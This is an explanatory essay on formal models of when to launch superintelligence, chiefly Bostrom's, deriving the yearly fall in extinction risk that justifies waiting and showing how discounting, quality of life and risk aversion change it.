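# How fast must AI risk fall to justify waiting? Break-even rates in models of when to launch superintelligence

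## Whether to launch and when to launch

A superintelligence is an AI system that would far outperform the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Some people who expect one soon think it would probably kill everybody. Others expect it to cure most diseases, and perhaps ageing too. Since 2020, a handful of economists and other writers have built formal models that weigh both possibilities to work out when to launch.

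The simplest of these models assume that somebody launches superintelligence on a chosen date. In reality it would probably arrive through many small advances and deployments, but a single date makes the trade-off easier to see. Before that date, safety researchers keep working, and the launch risk falls. This is the probability that launching on a given date causes the catastrophe in the model, usually human extinction. Meanwhile people keep dying of ordinary causes, and the world still faces wars, pandemics and other dangers. Each model therefore implies a break-even rate, which is the yearly fall in launch risk (in percentage points) at which waiting slightly longer is exactly as good as launching now. If the risk is falling faster than that, waiting slightly longer is better.

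Anyone working out a break-even rate first needs to separate the question of whether to ever launch superintelligence from the question of when to launch it.

### Now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) first considers whether to launch, using a short calculation he calls a go/no-go model. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person alive today has 40 years left. This is a rounded figure, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives people about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

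Write P for the launch risk. Launching now gives an average of (1 − P) × 1,400 further years, and never launching gives 40. Launching comes out ahead whenever

P < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

So a person who cared only about expected years of life should prefer launching immediately to never launching, even with a 95% chance that the launch kills everyone.

The limit is near 97% mainly because success is assumed to give people 1,400 years of life. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years to the 40 they would otherwise have, perhaps because ageing stays untreated. The limit then drops to 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is still a high risk to accept. The limit depends only on the ratio of the two lifespans, so it is 50% for somebody who thinks success would double remaining life. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections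 and suicides. But a reader who doubts that it would defeat ageing at all has no reason to accept a limit near 97%.

Both limits rise if life is better after a successful launch. If a year then is twice as good as a year now, the limit is 98.6% for the long lifespan and 66.7% for the short one, according to the tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If it is ten times as good, the limits are 99.7% and 93.3%.

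P is the probability that AI kills everyone. This could be lower than the probability that AI is misaligned (has goals its developers did not intend), because a misaligned system might leave some or all people alive. Bostrom therefore thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher still. He adds in a footnote that P could more generally stand for the expected fraction of people the launch kills. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch passes the test. The arithmetic is the same as for a 97% chance that everyone dies, but many people who might hesitate over that gamble would refuse outright a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people.

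The calculation also counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, so on that view extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of the present population. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he warns in the forum version might never get done. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, though it might be one component of a more plausible view. The restriction matters a great deal because his 2003 work had shown that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

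### Why the level of risk does not settle the date

Few people face, or want, a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, are about as pessimistic as anyone in this debate. Yet even they, as Bostrom reads them, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The 97% limit applies to a choice between now and never, so it is of little use when launching later is also an option.

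The models use hazard rates to compare launching now with launching later. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives the example of a catastrophe hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this adds up to 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened already.

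Bostrom treats ordinary death in the same way. When a hazard is constant, the average time until the event is one divided by the hazard, so 40 remaining years correspond to a mortality hazard of 1/40, or 0.025 a year. He calls this m0. The hazard after a successful launch, m1, is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007 a year. (In these terms the go/no-go limit is 1 − m1/m0.)

The world incurs launch risk once, at launch, whereas mortality adds deaths in every year of waiting. A launch risk of 20% means a one-in-five chance of extinction on the chosen day, whether the preparations took a month or a decade. The risk stays the same during the wait unless research reduces it.

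Now suppose that today's launch risk is 50%. Launching immediately gives 700 expected years, against 40 for never launching, so launching is much better than never launching. But suppose one more year of research would reduce the risk to 45%. People who live to see the later launch can then expect 770 years, and about 97.5% of people will live to see it. Including the year of waiting, the average is roughly 752 years, so waiting is better than launching now. If the year of research would reduce the risk only to 49.5%, waiting gives about 691 years, and launching now is better. The starting risk and the lives at stake are the same in both cases, so the different results come from how much the research reduces the risk.

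The table of optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows the same split. With a 50% launch risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait 9.4 years. The old limit reappears only in the row where safety research makes no progress. Waiting does not lower the risk there, so the only decision is whether to launch, and the best choice is to launch immediately at a risk of 95% and never at 99%.

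Those rates of 1% and 10% are proportional, which is easy to confuse with a fall in percentage points:

- If launch risk falls by 10% a year in proportion, a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Each year removes a tenth of whatever is left, so the yearly gain shrinks.
- If launch risk falls by 2 percentage points a year, a risk of 20% becomes 18% and then 16%, and it reaches zero after ten years.

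The benefit of waiting depends on how many percentage points the launch risk falls. If success means 1,400 years of life, each point off the risk adds 14 expected years for someone who lives to see the launch, whether the risk started at 80% or 5%. Reducing the risk by 10% a year takes 8 points off an 80% risk in the first year, but only half a point off a 5% risk. A forecast that the risk will fall by 10% a year is therefore little help in deciding whether to wait unless the starting risk is also known.

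### Surgery or roulette

Critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because someone who declines to play roulette stays healthy, whereas people will keep dying if humanity declines to develop AI. Around 170,000 people die every day, and most of those now alive will die within a few decades.

He prefers the analogy of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a daily risk of a fatal cardiac event that starts small and slowly rises. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health. The analogy covers both whether to launch and when. A patient who will soon die anyway may reasonably accept an operation with terrible odds, but may also delay it for a while if a more skilful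 surgeon or a safer method is on the way and the disease leaves enough time.

The surgery analogy seems to describe the trade-off correctly, and much better than roulette does, but it is weaker on who decides. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, whereas a launch would affect everyone, including people who had refused it. Jan Kulveit made a version of this point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, or a world they can understand. Leaving out those preferences gives the patient's decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that in the surgery case the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that laying out the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is a fair defence of doing the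 calculation, but it doesn't solve the lack of consent, and Bostrom himself expects that the processes that determine the outcome will probably not be the most legitimate ones.

Launching superintelligence differs from operating on one patient because it affects people with different life expectancies. The best launch date for an 85-year-old may be a bad one for a 15-year-old. Bostrom says that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. There is also no single decision-maker, since governments and competing companies all influence the timing and none of them controls it. Finally, surgeons can usually quote a death rate from earlier operations, but every launch risk in these models is an assumption because nobody has ever launched a superintelligence.

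Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because a badly run pause could do harm of its own, for instance by driving development into secret or military programmes. Olle Häggström nonetheless takes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster, and calls that position abhorrent. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor loosely in support of speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to slow down before full deployment. Despite the disclaimer, this leans towards speed in the early stages, although it also allows for a pause at the end.

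### The models

Five models account for most of the literature on this trade-off, and they do not all optimise the same thing. The earliest, Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes as minimalist, is used to find the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both the background risk that builds up while the world waits and the one-off risk of launching. *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Charles Jones that appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, has no launch date in this sense. Its planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant extinction risk each year, with the aim of maximising expected welfare, chiefly from consumption. Houlden (2024) extended that model to include growth without AI and pauses that make the AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the best launch date is the one that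 maximises the expected remaining years of life of people now alive, and his later variants adjust those years for quality, delay and aversion to risk.

Gan, unlike the others, asks when a regulator can keep two promises rather than which launch date is best. The regulator has promised a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a deadline for each advance in capability, without knowing how productive safety research will be. In Gan's model, a month of pause is worthwhile when the safety knowledge it adds reduces future risk by more than the risk the world incurs during that month. Gan identifies this as the same condition that Binder and Bostrom had reached.

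## Deriving the break-even rate

With a launch risk of 50%, a year of research was worth waiting for if it cut the risk to 45%, but not if it cut the risk only to 49.5%. The break-even rate lies between these two. An appendix to Bostrom's paper gives a formula for the expected remaining years of life for a launch at any time t, and we can use it to find the break-even rate exactly.

### Expected years for a launch at time t

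The model keeps the assumptions of the go/no-go calculation, with a mortality hazard of m0 = 1/40 a year before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Developers can launch whenever they like, and m0 stays constant until they do. (Real death rates rise steeply with age, so hardly anybody has a constant hazard of 1/40.) If P(t) is the launch risk at time t, the expected remaining years are

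E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

The first term is the average number of years people live before the launch. The quantity e^(−m0·t) is the share of today's population still alive at time t. The first term is zero if the launch happens today and 1/m0, or 40 years, if it never happens.

The second term is the share of people who live to see the launch, multiplied by the probability that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success brings. In the earlier example of a launch after one year at a risk of 45%, the first term is just under 1 year and the second is about 751 years, for the same total of 752 years.

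### When waiting pays

Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile if it makes E(t) larger, so the next step is to differentiate. Write P′ for the rate at which the launch risk is changing, which is negative while the risk is falling. The first term of E(t) has the derivative e^(−m0·t). The second term needs the product rule, because both the share of people alive and the launch risk change with time. Together they give

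E′(t) = e^(−m0·t) × [1 − m0(1 − P)/m1 − P′/m1]

The factor in front of the bracket is always positive, so waiting helps whenever the bracket is positive. Multiplying the bracket by m1 and rearranging gives the condition

−P′ > m0(1 − P) − m1

The left side is the yearly fall in launch risk, and the right side is the break-even rate. Bostrom doesn't write the condition in this form, because his appendix sets the derivative to zero and solves directly for the best launch time. That requires him to assume that launch risk falls by a constant proportion each year, but the condition itself holds for any smooth path of risk.

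In a group of 10,000 people facing a launch risk of 20%, about 250 die of ordinary causes during a year of waiting. Had the launch gone ahead at the start of the year, each of those 250 would have had an 80% chance of a 1,400-year life, so the delay loses 200 long lives on average. The term m0(1 − P) represents this loss.

Waiting a year also has a small benefit. People who survive a later launch still get their 1,400 years, plus a year of ordinary life beforehand. A year is 1/1,400 of a long life, so one more year for 10,000 people is equivalent to about 7 long lives. This benefit is the term m1, which reduces the loss from waiting.

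The net cost is therefore about 193 long lives per 10,000 people, or 1.93%. Research done during the year has to raise the chance of a successful launch by at least 1.93 percentage points to make up for it. (Strictly, the condition applies to a very short wait. Stretching it to a whole year introduces small errors, since fewer people are alive at the end of the year to benefit from the safer launch.)

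### Break-even rates at different levels of risk

With m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, the condition above gives the following rates, which do not appear in Bostrom's paper.

| Launch risk now | Break-even rate (percentage points a year) | Equivalent proportional fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 | 91% |
| 5% | 2.30 | 37% |
| 20% | 1.93 | 9% |
| 50% | 1.18 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.06% |

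Dividing the break-even rate by the launch risk converts the second column into the third. At a risk of 20%, this gives 0.0193/0.20, or 0.096 a year. This rate applies continuously to the remaining risk, so over a full year it removes 1 − e^(−0.096), or about 9%, of the risk.

The break-even rate falls as the launch risk rises. People who die during the wait lose their chance of a long life, but that chance is smaller when the launch is more likely to kill them. At a risk of 95%, someone who dies the year before the launch loses only a 5% chance of surviving it, so even very slow safety research can justify a delay.

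The break-even rate approaches its maximum of m0 − m1, or about 2.43 points a year, as the launch risk P goes to zero. If the risk is falling faster than that, waiting slightly longer is better at any level of risk. The break-even rate reaches zero when P is about 97%, the same limit as in the choice between launching now and never launching. Above that limit the rate is negative, so waiting beats launching even if research doesn't reduce the risk.

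The last column of the table runs from 0.06% to 91%, a much wider range than the middle column, because a low risk leaves little for research to remove. About 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting whether the risk is 1% or 5%, but a risk of 1% can fall by at most one percentage point. Even if research were certain to eliminate that risk, it would have to do so within about five months, or the deaths during the wait would outweigh the benefit. The limit is a little over two years at a starting risk of 5%, about nine years at 20%, and about 29 years at 50%. These are the longest waits the model could justify at each starting risk, however good the research turned out to be.

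The break-even rate is a speed, like a car's speed in kilometres per hour, so the risk does not have to keep falling at that rate for a whole year. The rate can therefore be 2.40 points a year even when the launch risk is only 1%.

### From the break-even rate to a launch date

Finding a launch date requires a forecast of how the launch risk will fall. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. He converts this into a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g), so progress of 10% a year corresponds to r = 0.105. The launch risk P at time t is then its starting value multiplied by e^(−rt), and it falls at speed rP.

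The wait should end when rP has dropped to the break-even rate. Setting the two equal gives

P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where P* is the launch risk at which to stop waiting. If the risk is already below P*, the best choice is to launch now. Otherwise the best wait is the time that the risk takes to fall from its starting value, p0, to P*:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0 / P*)

This is the same as the solution in Bostrom's appendix, with the terms grouped differently.

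If the launch risk starts at 20% and progress cuts it by 10% a year, the risk initially falls at 0.105 × 20, or 2.11 points a year. The break-even rate is 1.93, so waiting is slightly better than launching immediately. The decline slows as the risk gets smaller, while the break-even rate rises because each person who dies during the wait loses more when the launch would have been safer. The two rates meet at 1.96 points a year, when the launch risk is 18.6%. The risk reaches that level after 0.67 years, or about eight months.

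Waiting those eight months raises the expected years only from 1,120 to about 1,121. Waiting five years would reduce the launch risk to 11.8% and still give 1,094 expected years, about 2% below the maximum. Because the result changes so little over several years, a fairly small consideration that the formula leaves out could move the best date by years.

The table below shows the waits Bostrom gives for 49 combinations of starting risk and progress, with "now" meaning an immediate launch. The last column, added to Bostrom's figures, is P* calculated from the formula.

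| Yearly progress | 1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk | 99% risk | Risk at which waiting stops (P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now | now | never | 97.1% |
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years | 93.4% |
| 1% | now | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years (printed as 14.3) | 35.5 years | 69.3% |
| 10% | now | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years | 18.6% |
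| 50% | now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.04% |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

One cell in the forum version of the table looks like a misprint. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as the cell to its left, but the formula gives 31.4 years. A reader who recoded the model reported the same error in the comments on Bostrom's post. The formula reproduces all the other waits, and correcting this one does not change the overall pattern.

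The waits also agree with the break-even rates. At a risk of 5%, for example, the break-even rate equals a proportional fall of 37% a year, and the best choice in the table changes from launching now to waiting as annual progress rises from 10% to 50%. At a risk of 20%, progress of 10% a year only just exceeds the 9% needed, so the wait is short. At a risk of 1%, progress of 90% a year is just short of the 91% needed, so the best choice is to launch now.

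### Why slow and fast progress both give short waits

In most columns, the wait gets longer and then shorter as progress speeds up. At a starting risk of 80%, the best choice is to launch now if progress is 0.1% a year. The wait is 14.3 years at 1%, peaks at about 20 years at around 2.5% (between the rates in the table), and falls to 13.8 years at 10% and 1.1 years at 99%. At a starting risk of 20%, the wait peaks at about 3.3 years, when progress is around 24% a year.

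The longest waits are justified when research progresses at an intermediate rate, because each further year lowers the launch risk enough to be worthwhile, but removing most of the risk takes many years. If progress is very slow, the risk never falls fast enough to make up for the deaths during the wait. Very fast progress removes nearly all the risk after a short wait, so waiting longer gains little. Bostrom gives much the same explanation.

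Very slow and very fast progress both lead to early launches, but at very different levels of risk. If the risk of extinction starts at 80%, progress of 0.1% a year leads to an immediate launch at that risk, while progress of 99% a year leads to a launch about 13 months later, when the risk has fallen to half a percent. A short recommended wait could therefore mean either a high or a low risk at launch.

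### How much the 1,400 years matter

One commenter on Bostrom's post objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. The commenter argued that with a million or a billion years instead, launching immediately would be optimal in the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when AI risk is quite high. He replied that in his later models, which add discounting and risk aversion, launching immediately is not always optimal, even with lifespans of a billion years.

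He could have replied more strongly that the objection fails even for the basic model. The lifespan after a successful launch affects the break-even rate only through m1, which is already only 1/1,400, so making it smaller hardly changes the rate. With a million years of life, the break-even rate at a risk of 20% rises from 1.93 to 2.00 points a year. If progress is 10% a year, the wait shortens from eight months to about five. At a starting risk of 50%, it shortens from 9.4 years to 9.1. A longer life makes a successful launch more valuable, but it also increases what a failed launch would lose, and the two effects nearly cancel.

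Assuming a shorter lifespan after success changes the results far more. If success leaves ageing untreated and gives people 60 years instead of 40, the break-even rate at a risk of 20% is only 0.33 points a year. With progress of 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to almost 11 years. People who die during the wait lose much less, because they had only 20 extra years to gain. So the short waits in the table depend on superintelligence greatly extending life, but not on whether it extends life to 1,400 years or to a million.

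### Slope and level

The break-even rule depends mainly on how fast the launch risk is falling. A rule that developers should wait until superintelligence is safe enough depends instead on the level of that risk, so the two rules can lead to opposite decisions.

A world with a launch risk of 4% that is falling by 3 percentage points a year has a break-even rate of 2.33 points a year, so under the rule it should wait a little longer. A world with a risk of 30% that is falling by 1 point a year has a break-even rate of 1.68 points, so it should launch now, although its launch is more than seven times as likely to kill everyone.

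The level of risk matters in this rule only because it affects the break-even rate. A higher launch risk lowers the rate of progress needed to justify waiting. High risk alone justifies waiting only above 97%, so if research stalls for good, the rule is to launch at any lower risk. With steady progress of 1% a year, the rule is to wait until the risk falls to 69%.

Discouraging news about safety research can therefore be a reason to launch sooner. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and experts expect it to fall by 10% a year. The best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 18.6%. If they then learn that the risk will fall by only 1% a year, the best plan is to launch immediately, at 50%. A regulator with a fixed ceiling on catastrophic risk, like the one in Gan's model, would respond to the same news by delaying the launch.

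The reader who recoded the model raised a similar case in the comments on Bostrom's post. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the model launches after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The reader asked why it would not wait a few decades for the risk to fall close to zero. In the model, waiting 40 years would reduce the launch risk to about 6%, but only 37% of today's population would still be alive to benefit, and expected life would fall from 774 years to about 507. That is a good reason to launch early if only people now alive count, but a much weaker one for anyone who also cares about the people born during those 40 years.

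The condition also compares launching now only with waiting slightly longer. This is enough when the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. Progress in percentage points then keeps slowing while the break-even rate keeps rising, so once waiting stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. But real research might stall and then recover. Suppose the launch risk is stuck at 30%, and everyone knows that a breakthrough will eventually cut it to 5%. Until the breakthrough arrives, the condition favors launching, because waiting another month doesn't reduce the risk. Yet it is worth waiting up to about 12 and a half years for the breakthrough. So when the risk is falling more slowly than the break-even rate, that is a reason to launch only if progress is unlikely to recover soon.

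The model will eventually recommend launching, as long as research continues to make progress. The same reader also worried that it never would, because if it recommends a three-year delay today, and the people alive next year have the same life expectancy as people today, it seems that it should recommend another three-year delay next year. But the stopping point P* does not depend on the starting risk or the date, so after a year of waiting, the launch risk is a year closer to P* and the recommended delay has shrunk to two years. The delay would keep renewing only if the forecast progress repeatedly failed to occur and the forecasters never revised their forecast.

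Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is good advice, especially for the waiting times. At a 20% launch risk, whether to wait at all depends on whether safety progress is 9% or 10% a year, and nobody can forecast safety research that precisely. The break-even rates are more robust because they depend only on the current launch risk and the two mortality hazards. In the basic model, at any launch risk up to 20%, the risk must fall by about 2 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

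## Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

The break-even rate of about 2 points a year comes from a model that values every year of life equally, however far in the future, and assumes that life after a launch is longer but no better. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions in three further appendices. At launch risks between 20% and 50%, the break-even rate then ranges from slightly below zero to above 4 points a year.

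### A more general break-even rate

The pure time discount rate, rho, is the yearly rate at which the value of future life falls in the model solely because it comes later. With rho at 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% as much as a year of life today. Bostrom excludes from rho the risk that people die before they can enjoy a later benefit, which is the usual practical reason for discounting, because the mortality hazards already cover it. He also gives each year of life a quality weight, q0 before the launch and q1 after a successful one.

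The formula then needs three quantities:

- B = m0 + rho is the yearly rate at which delay shrinks the value of a launch, through deaths and through impatience.
- A = q0 / (m0 + rho) is the value of never launching.
- C = q1 / (m1 + rho) is the value of a successful launch today.

The expected value of launching at time t is

E(t) = A × (1 − e^(−Bt)) + C × e^(−Bt) × (1 − P(t))

Differentiating this as before shows that waiting slightly longer is worthwhile when

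−P′ > B × (1 − P − A/C)

The right side is the general break-even rate. (One line of Bostrom's appendix on discounting has an exponential on the wrong side of an equation, but his final formula for the launch date is correct.)

Launching now is worth (1 − P) × C and never launching is worth A. The difference is the surplus from launching, and each year of delay loses a fraction B of it. Cutting the launch risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of C. The break-even rate is the number of percentage points the risk must fall each year to make up for that year's loss.

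For example, in the undiscounted model with a launch risk of 20%, the surplus is 1,120 − 40 = 1,080 years. A year of delay loses 2.5% of that, or 27 years. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 14 years, so the break-even rate is 27/14, or 1.93 percentage points per year, as before.

The table below repeats this calculation for four settings, all with a launch risk of 20%. The values are in discounted years of life at today's quality.

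| Setting | Never launching (A) | Successful launch (C) | Surplus from launching now | Loss from a year's delay | Break-even rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 40 | 1,400 | 1,080 | 27 | 1.93 |
| 3% discounting | 18.2 | 32.6 | 7.9 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 33.9 | 1.87 | 2.86 |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 18.2 | 325.6 | 242.3 | 13.3 | 4.09 |

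Discounting at 3% reduces an expected 1,400 years to the equivalent of 32.6. Living exactly 100 more years, guaranteed, would be worth 31.7, so someone who discounted at this rate would see little difference between living one more century and living fourteen. Discounting reduces the value of success from 35 times that of never launching to only 1.8 times.

### Why discounting can favour either waiting or launching

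Raising the discount rate from zero to 3% lowers the break-even rate from 1.93 to 1.33 points, which favours waiting. But if life after the launch is twice as good, the same change favours launching, because it raises the break-even rate from 1.96 to 2.86 points.

The reason is easier to see in another form of the formula. Since A × B is just q0, the break-even rate equals

(m0 + rho) × (1 − P) − (m1 + rho) × q0/q1

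The discount rate appears twice. In the first term, a higher rate increases the loss from postponing the benefits of a launch. In the second, it shrinks those benefits, most of which lie far in the future, relative to the ordinary years people live while they wait. Each extra point of discounting therefore adds 1 − P to the break-even rate and subtracts q0/q1 from it.

If life is no better after the launch, q0/q1 is 1 and each point of discounting lowers the break-even rate by P, so discounting always favours waiting. At a risk of 20%, three points of discounting lower the rate by 0.6, from 1.93 to 1.33. If life is twice as good after the launch, each point adds 0.8 and subtracts 0.5, so three points raise the rate by 0.9.

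Bostrom notices this reversal and attributes it to the size of the gap in quality, but the formula shows that it also depends on the launch risk. Discounting favours launching only if quality of life improves by a factor of more than 1/(1 − P), which is 1.25 at a risk of 20%, 2 at 50% and 5 at 80%. His tables contain examples of both effects when quality doubles. The waits below come from those tables, except the two undiscounted waits with doubled quality, which follow from the formula.

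| Discount rate | Same quality, 50% risk, 10% progress | Twice as good, 50% risk, 10% progress | Twice as good, 80% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 12.9 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 31.4 years |

In the middle column, waiting ends at a risk below 28%, where a doubling of quality is enough to make impatience a reason to launch. In the last column, progress is so slow that waiting ends at a risk of 58% or more, where a doubling isn't enough and more discounting means a longer wait.

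### Why a better future has a limited effect

Without discounting, quality of life after superintelligence hardly affects the break-even rate, because 1,400 years of life is already far more than the 40 that people would otherwise have. Making the 1,400 years ten times as good raises the break-even rate at a 20% risk only from 1.93 to 1.99 percentage points.

With 3% discounting, quality matters much more, though further improvements add less and less. The first doubling raises the break-even rate by 1.53 points. Going from twice as good to ten times as good adds another 1.23, and going from there to infinitely good adds only 0.31. The rate cannot exceed B × (1 − P), which is 4.4 points a year at a 20% launch risk. So if research is removing 5 points a year from that risk, it is worth waiting a little longer, however good the future would be.

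The limit exists for much the same reason that a million-year lifespan hardly changed the basic model. A better future increases the loss from a failed launch as well as the loss from delay. Once ordinary life barely counts in comparison, the best policy is the one that maximises the chance of reaching that future.

Bostrom states the limit as a maximum for the risk at which to stop waiting, B/(B + r). With 3% discounting and progress of 10% a year, that maximum is 34%. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 11.3 years if life gets no better, 6.7 years if it becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. Even for an infinitely good life it is 3.6 years, so the promise of utopia does not justify launching however high the risk. For anyone who discounts at about 3%, making life twice as good shortens the wait more than any further improvement could.

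### When waiting wins without any progress

At a launch risk of 50%, with 3% discounting and no gain in quality, the break-even rate is

0.055 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.558) = −0.0032

or −0.32 points a year. Launching now is worth half of 32.6, or 16.3 discounted years, while never launching is worth 18.2. The surplus from launching is negative, so postponing the launch is a gain in itself. Waiting is better even if the risk never falls, and would still be better if the risk were slowly rising, as long as it rose by less than 0.32 points a year.

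This is why "Never" appears so often in Bostrom's table for 3% discounting. In the row with no safety progress, it appears for every starting risk of 50% or more, compared with only 99% when there is no discounting.

The break-even rate turns negative when P exceeds 1 − A/C, a more general form of the old go/no-go limit. If life gets no better after the launch, this limit is 97% without discounting, 61% with a discount rate of 1.5%, 44% with 3% and 32% with 5%. So the claim that a 95% risk of extinction can be worth taking depends on giving full weight to life many centuries from now. But with 3% discounting, the limit rises from 44% to 72% if life becomes twice as good, and to 94% if it becomes ten times as good.

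In the same table, if progress is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years from a starting risk of 50% and 612 years from 80%. Under the model's constant death rate, fewer than 2,000 of today's 8 billion people would still be alive after 612 years. In reality, none would be. For a calculation that counts only people now alive, waits this long amount to never launching.

It is far from obvious that anyone should discount at 3% in this sense. Bostrom gives no argument for it, saying only that decision-makers are sometimes supposed to have such a preference. Without discounting, though, the high limits depend on people living for centuries, which no medicine has yet made possible.

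### Diminishing value of extra years

So far a life of 80 years has counted for twice as much as a life of 40 (apart from discounting). Bostrom doubts that most people value life that way. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails, even with a small bonus added.

He represents this with a standard function from economics called constant relative risk aversion:

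u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years from now on, and γ (gamma) is the curvature. With γ at zero, all years count equally. Bostrom's main value is 0.26, which makes utility proportional to x^0.74, so doubling x multiplies its utility by 1.67 instead of 2. The best launch date is the one that maximises

P × u(years if the launch fails) + (1 − P) × u(years if it succeeds)

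The value of 0.26 comes from health economics, where estimates of the exponent typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85. Among other studies, Bostrom cites *Towards a better QALY model*, by Abellán-Perpiñán, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006). (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a unit that combines length and quality of life.) The working-paper version, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, describes two surveys of the Spanish public. In one, 977 people said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in various states of ill health. In the other, 300 people compared sequences that mixed the same states with periods of full health. The researchers then used the first group's answers to predict the second group's. A power function, the same form as Bostrom's, predicted them clearly better than a straight line or an exponential curve, and the best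 exponent was 0.65.

This is decent evidence that extra years have diminishing value, but applying it to superintelligence is hard to justify. The questions covered periods of about a decade and asked people to trade length of life against health, without any gamble. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that the exponent may already include time preference. Bostrom applies the exponent to years he has already discounted at 3%, so he may be counting time preference twice.

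His results combine this curvature with 3% discounting and life that is twice as good after a launch. In them, risk aversion makes the waits moderately longer. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, compared with 6.7 without risk aversion. It is 7.7 years with a curvature of 0.15 and 9.0 years with 0.35. At a starting risk of 20%, risk aversion changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years.

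The effect on the break-even rate looks larger. If the launch risk is 20% after a year of waiting, the rate is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.86 without risk aversion. Part of this drop occurs because Bostrom applies the curve to the average years people get if the launch succeeds or fails, rather than to each person's own years. When 2.5% of people die during a year of waiting, the formula treats that as a slightly shorter life for everybody, although those people lose all their remaining years. I estimate that counting each death as a total loss would add roughly half a point to the break-even rate.

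### Where the three-day waits come from

Two entries in Bostrom's table for risk aversion look odd. At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is 3.1 days if safety progress is 0.1% a year, and 4.2 days if it is 1%. Safety research can't be the reason for these waits, because even at 1% a year, four days of it would lower the launch risk by about 0.002 percentage points.

The reason is that the value of a little more life grows without limit as a person's total of future years approaches zero. At a total of x, this value is proportional to x^(−0.26), so it is about 14 times as high after one day as after 65 discounted years, and far higher still after one second. If developers launch immediately and the launch fails, everyone's total is zero. Securing a few days of life before the launch is therefore worth more than what is lost by slightly delaying the benefits.

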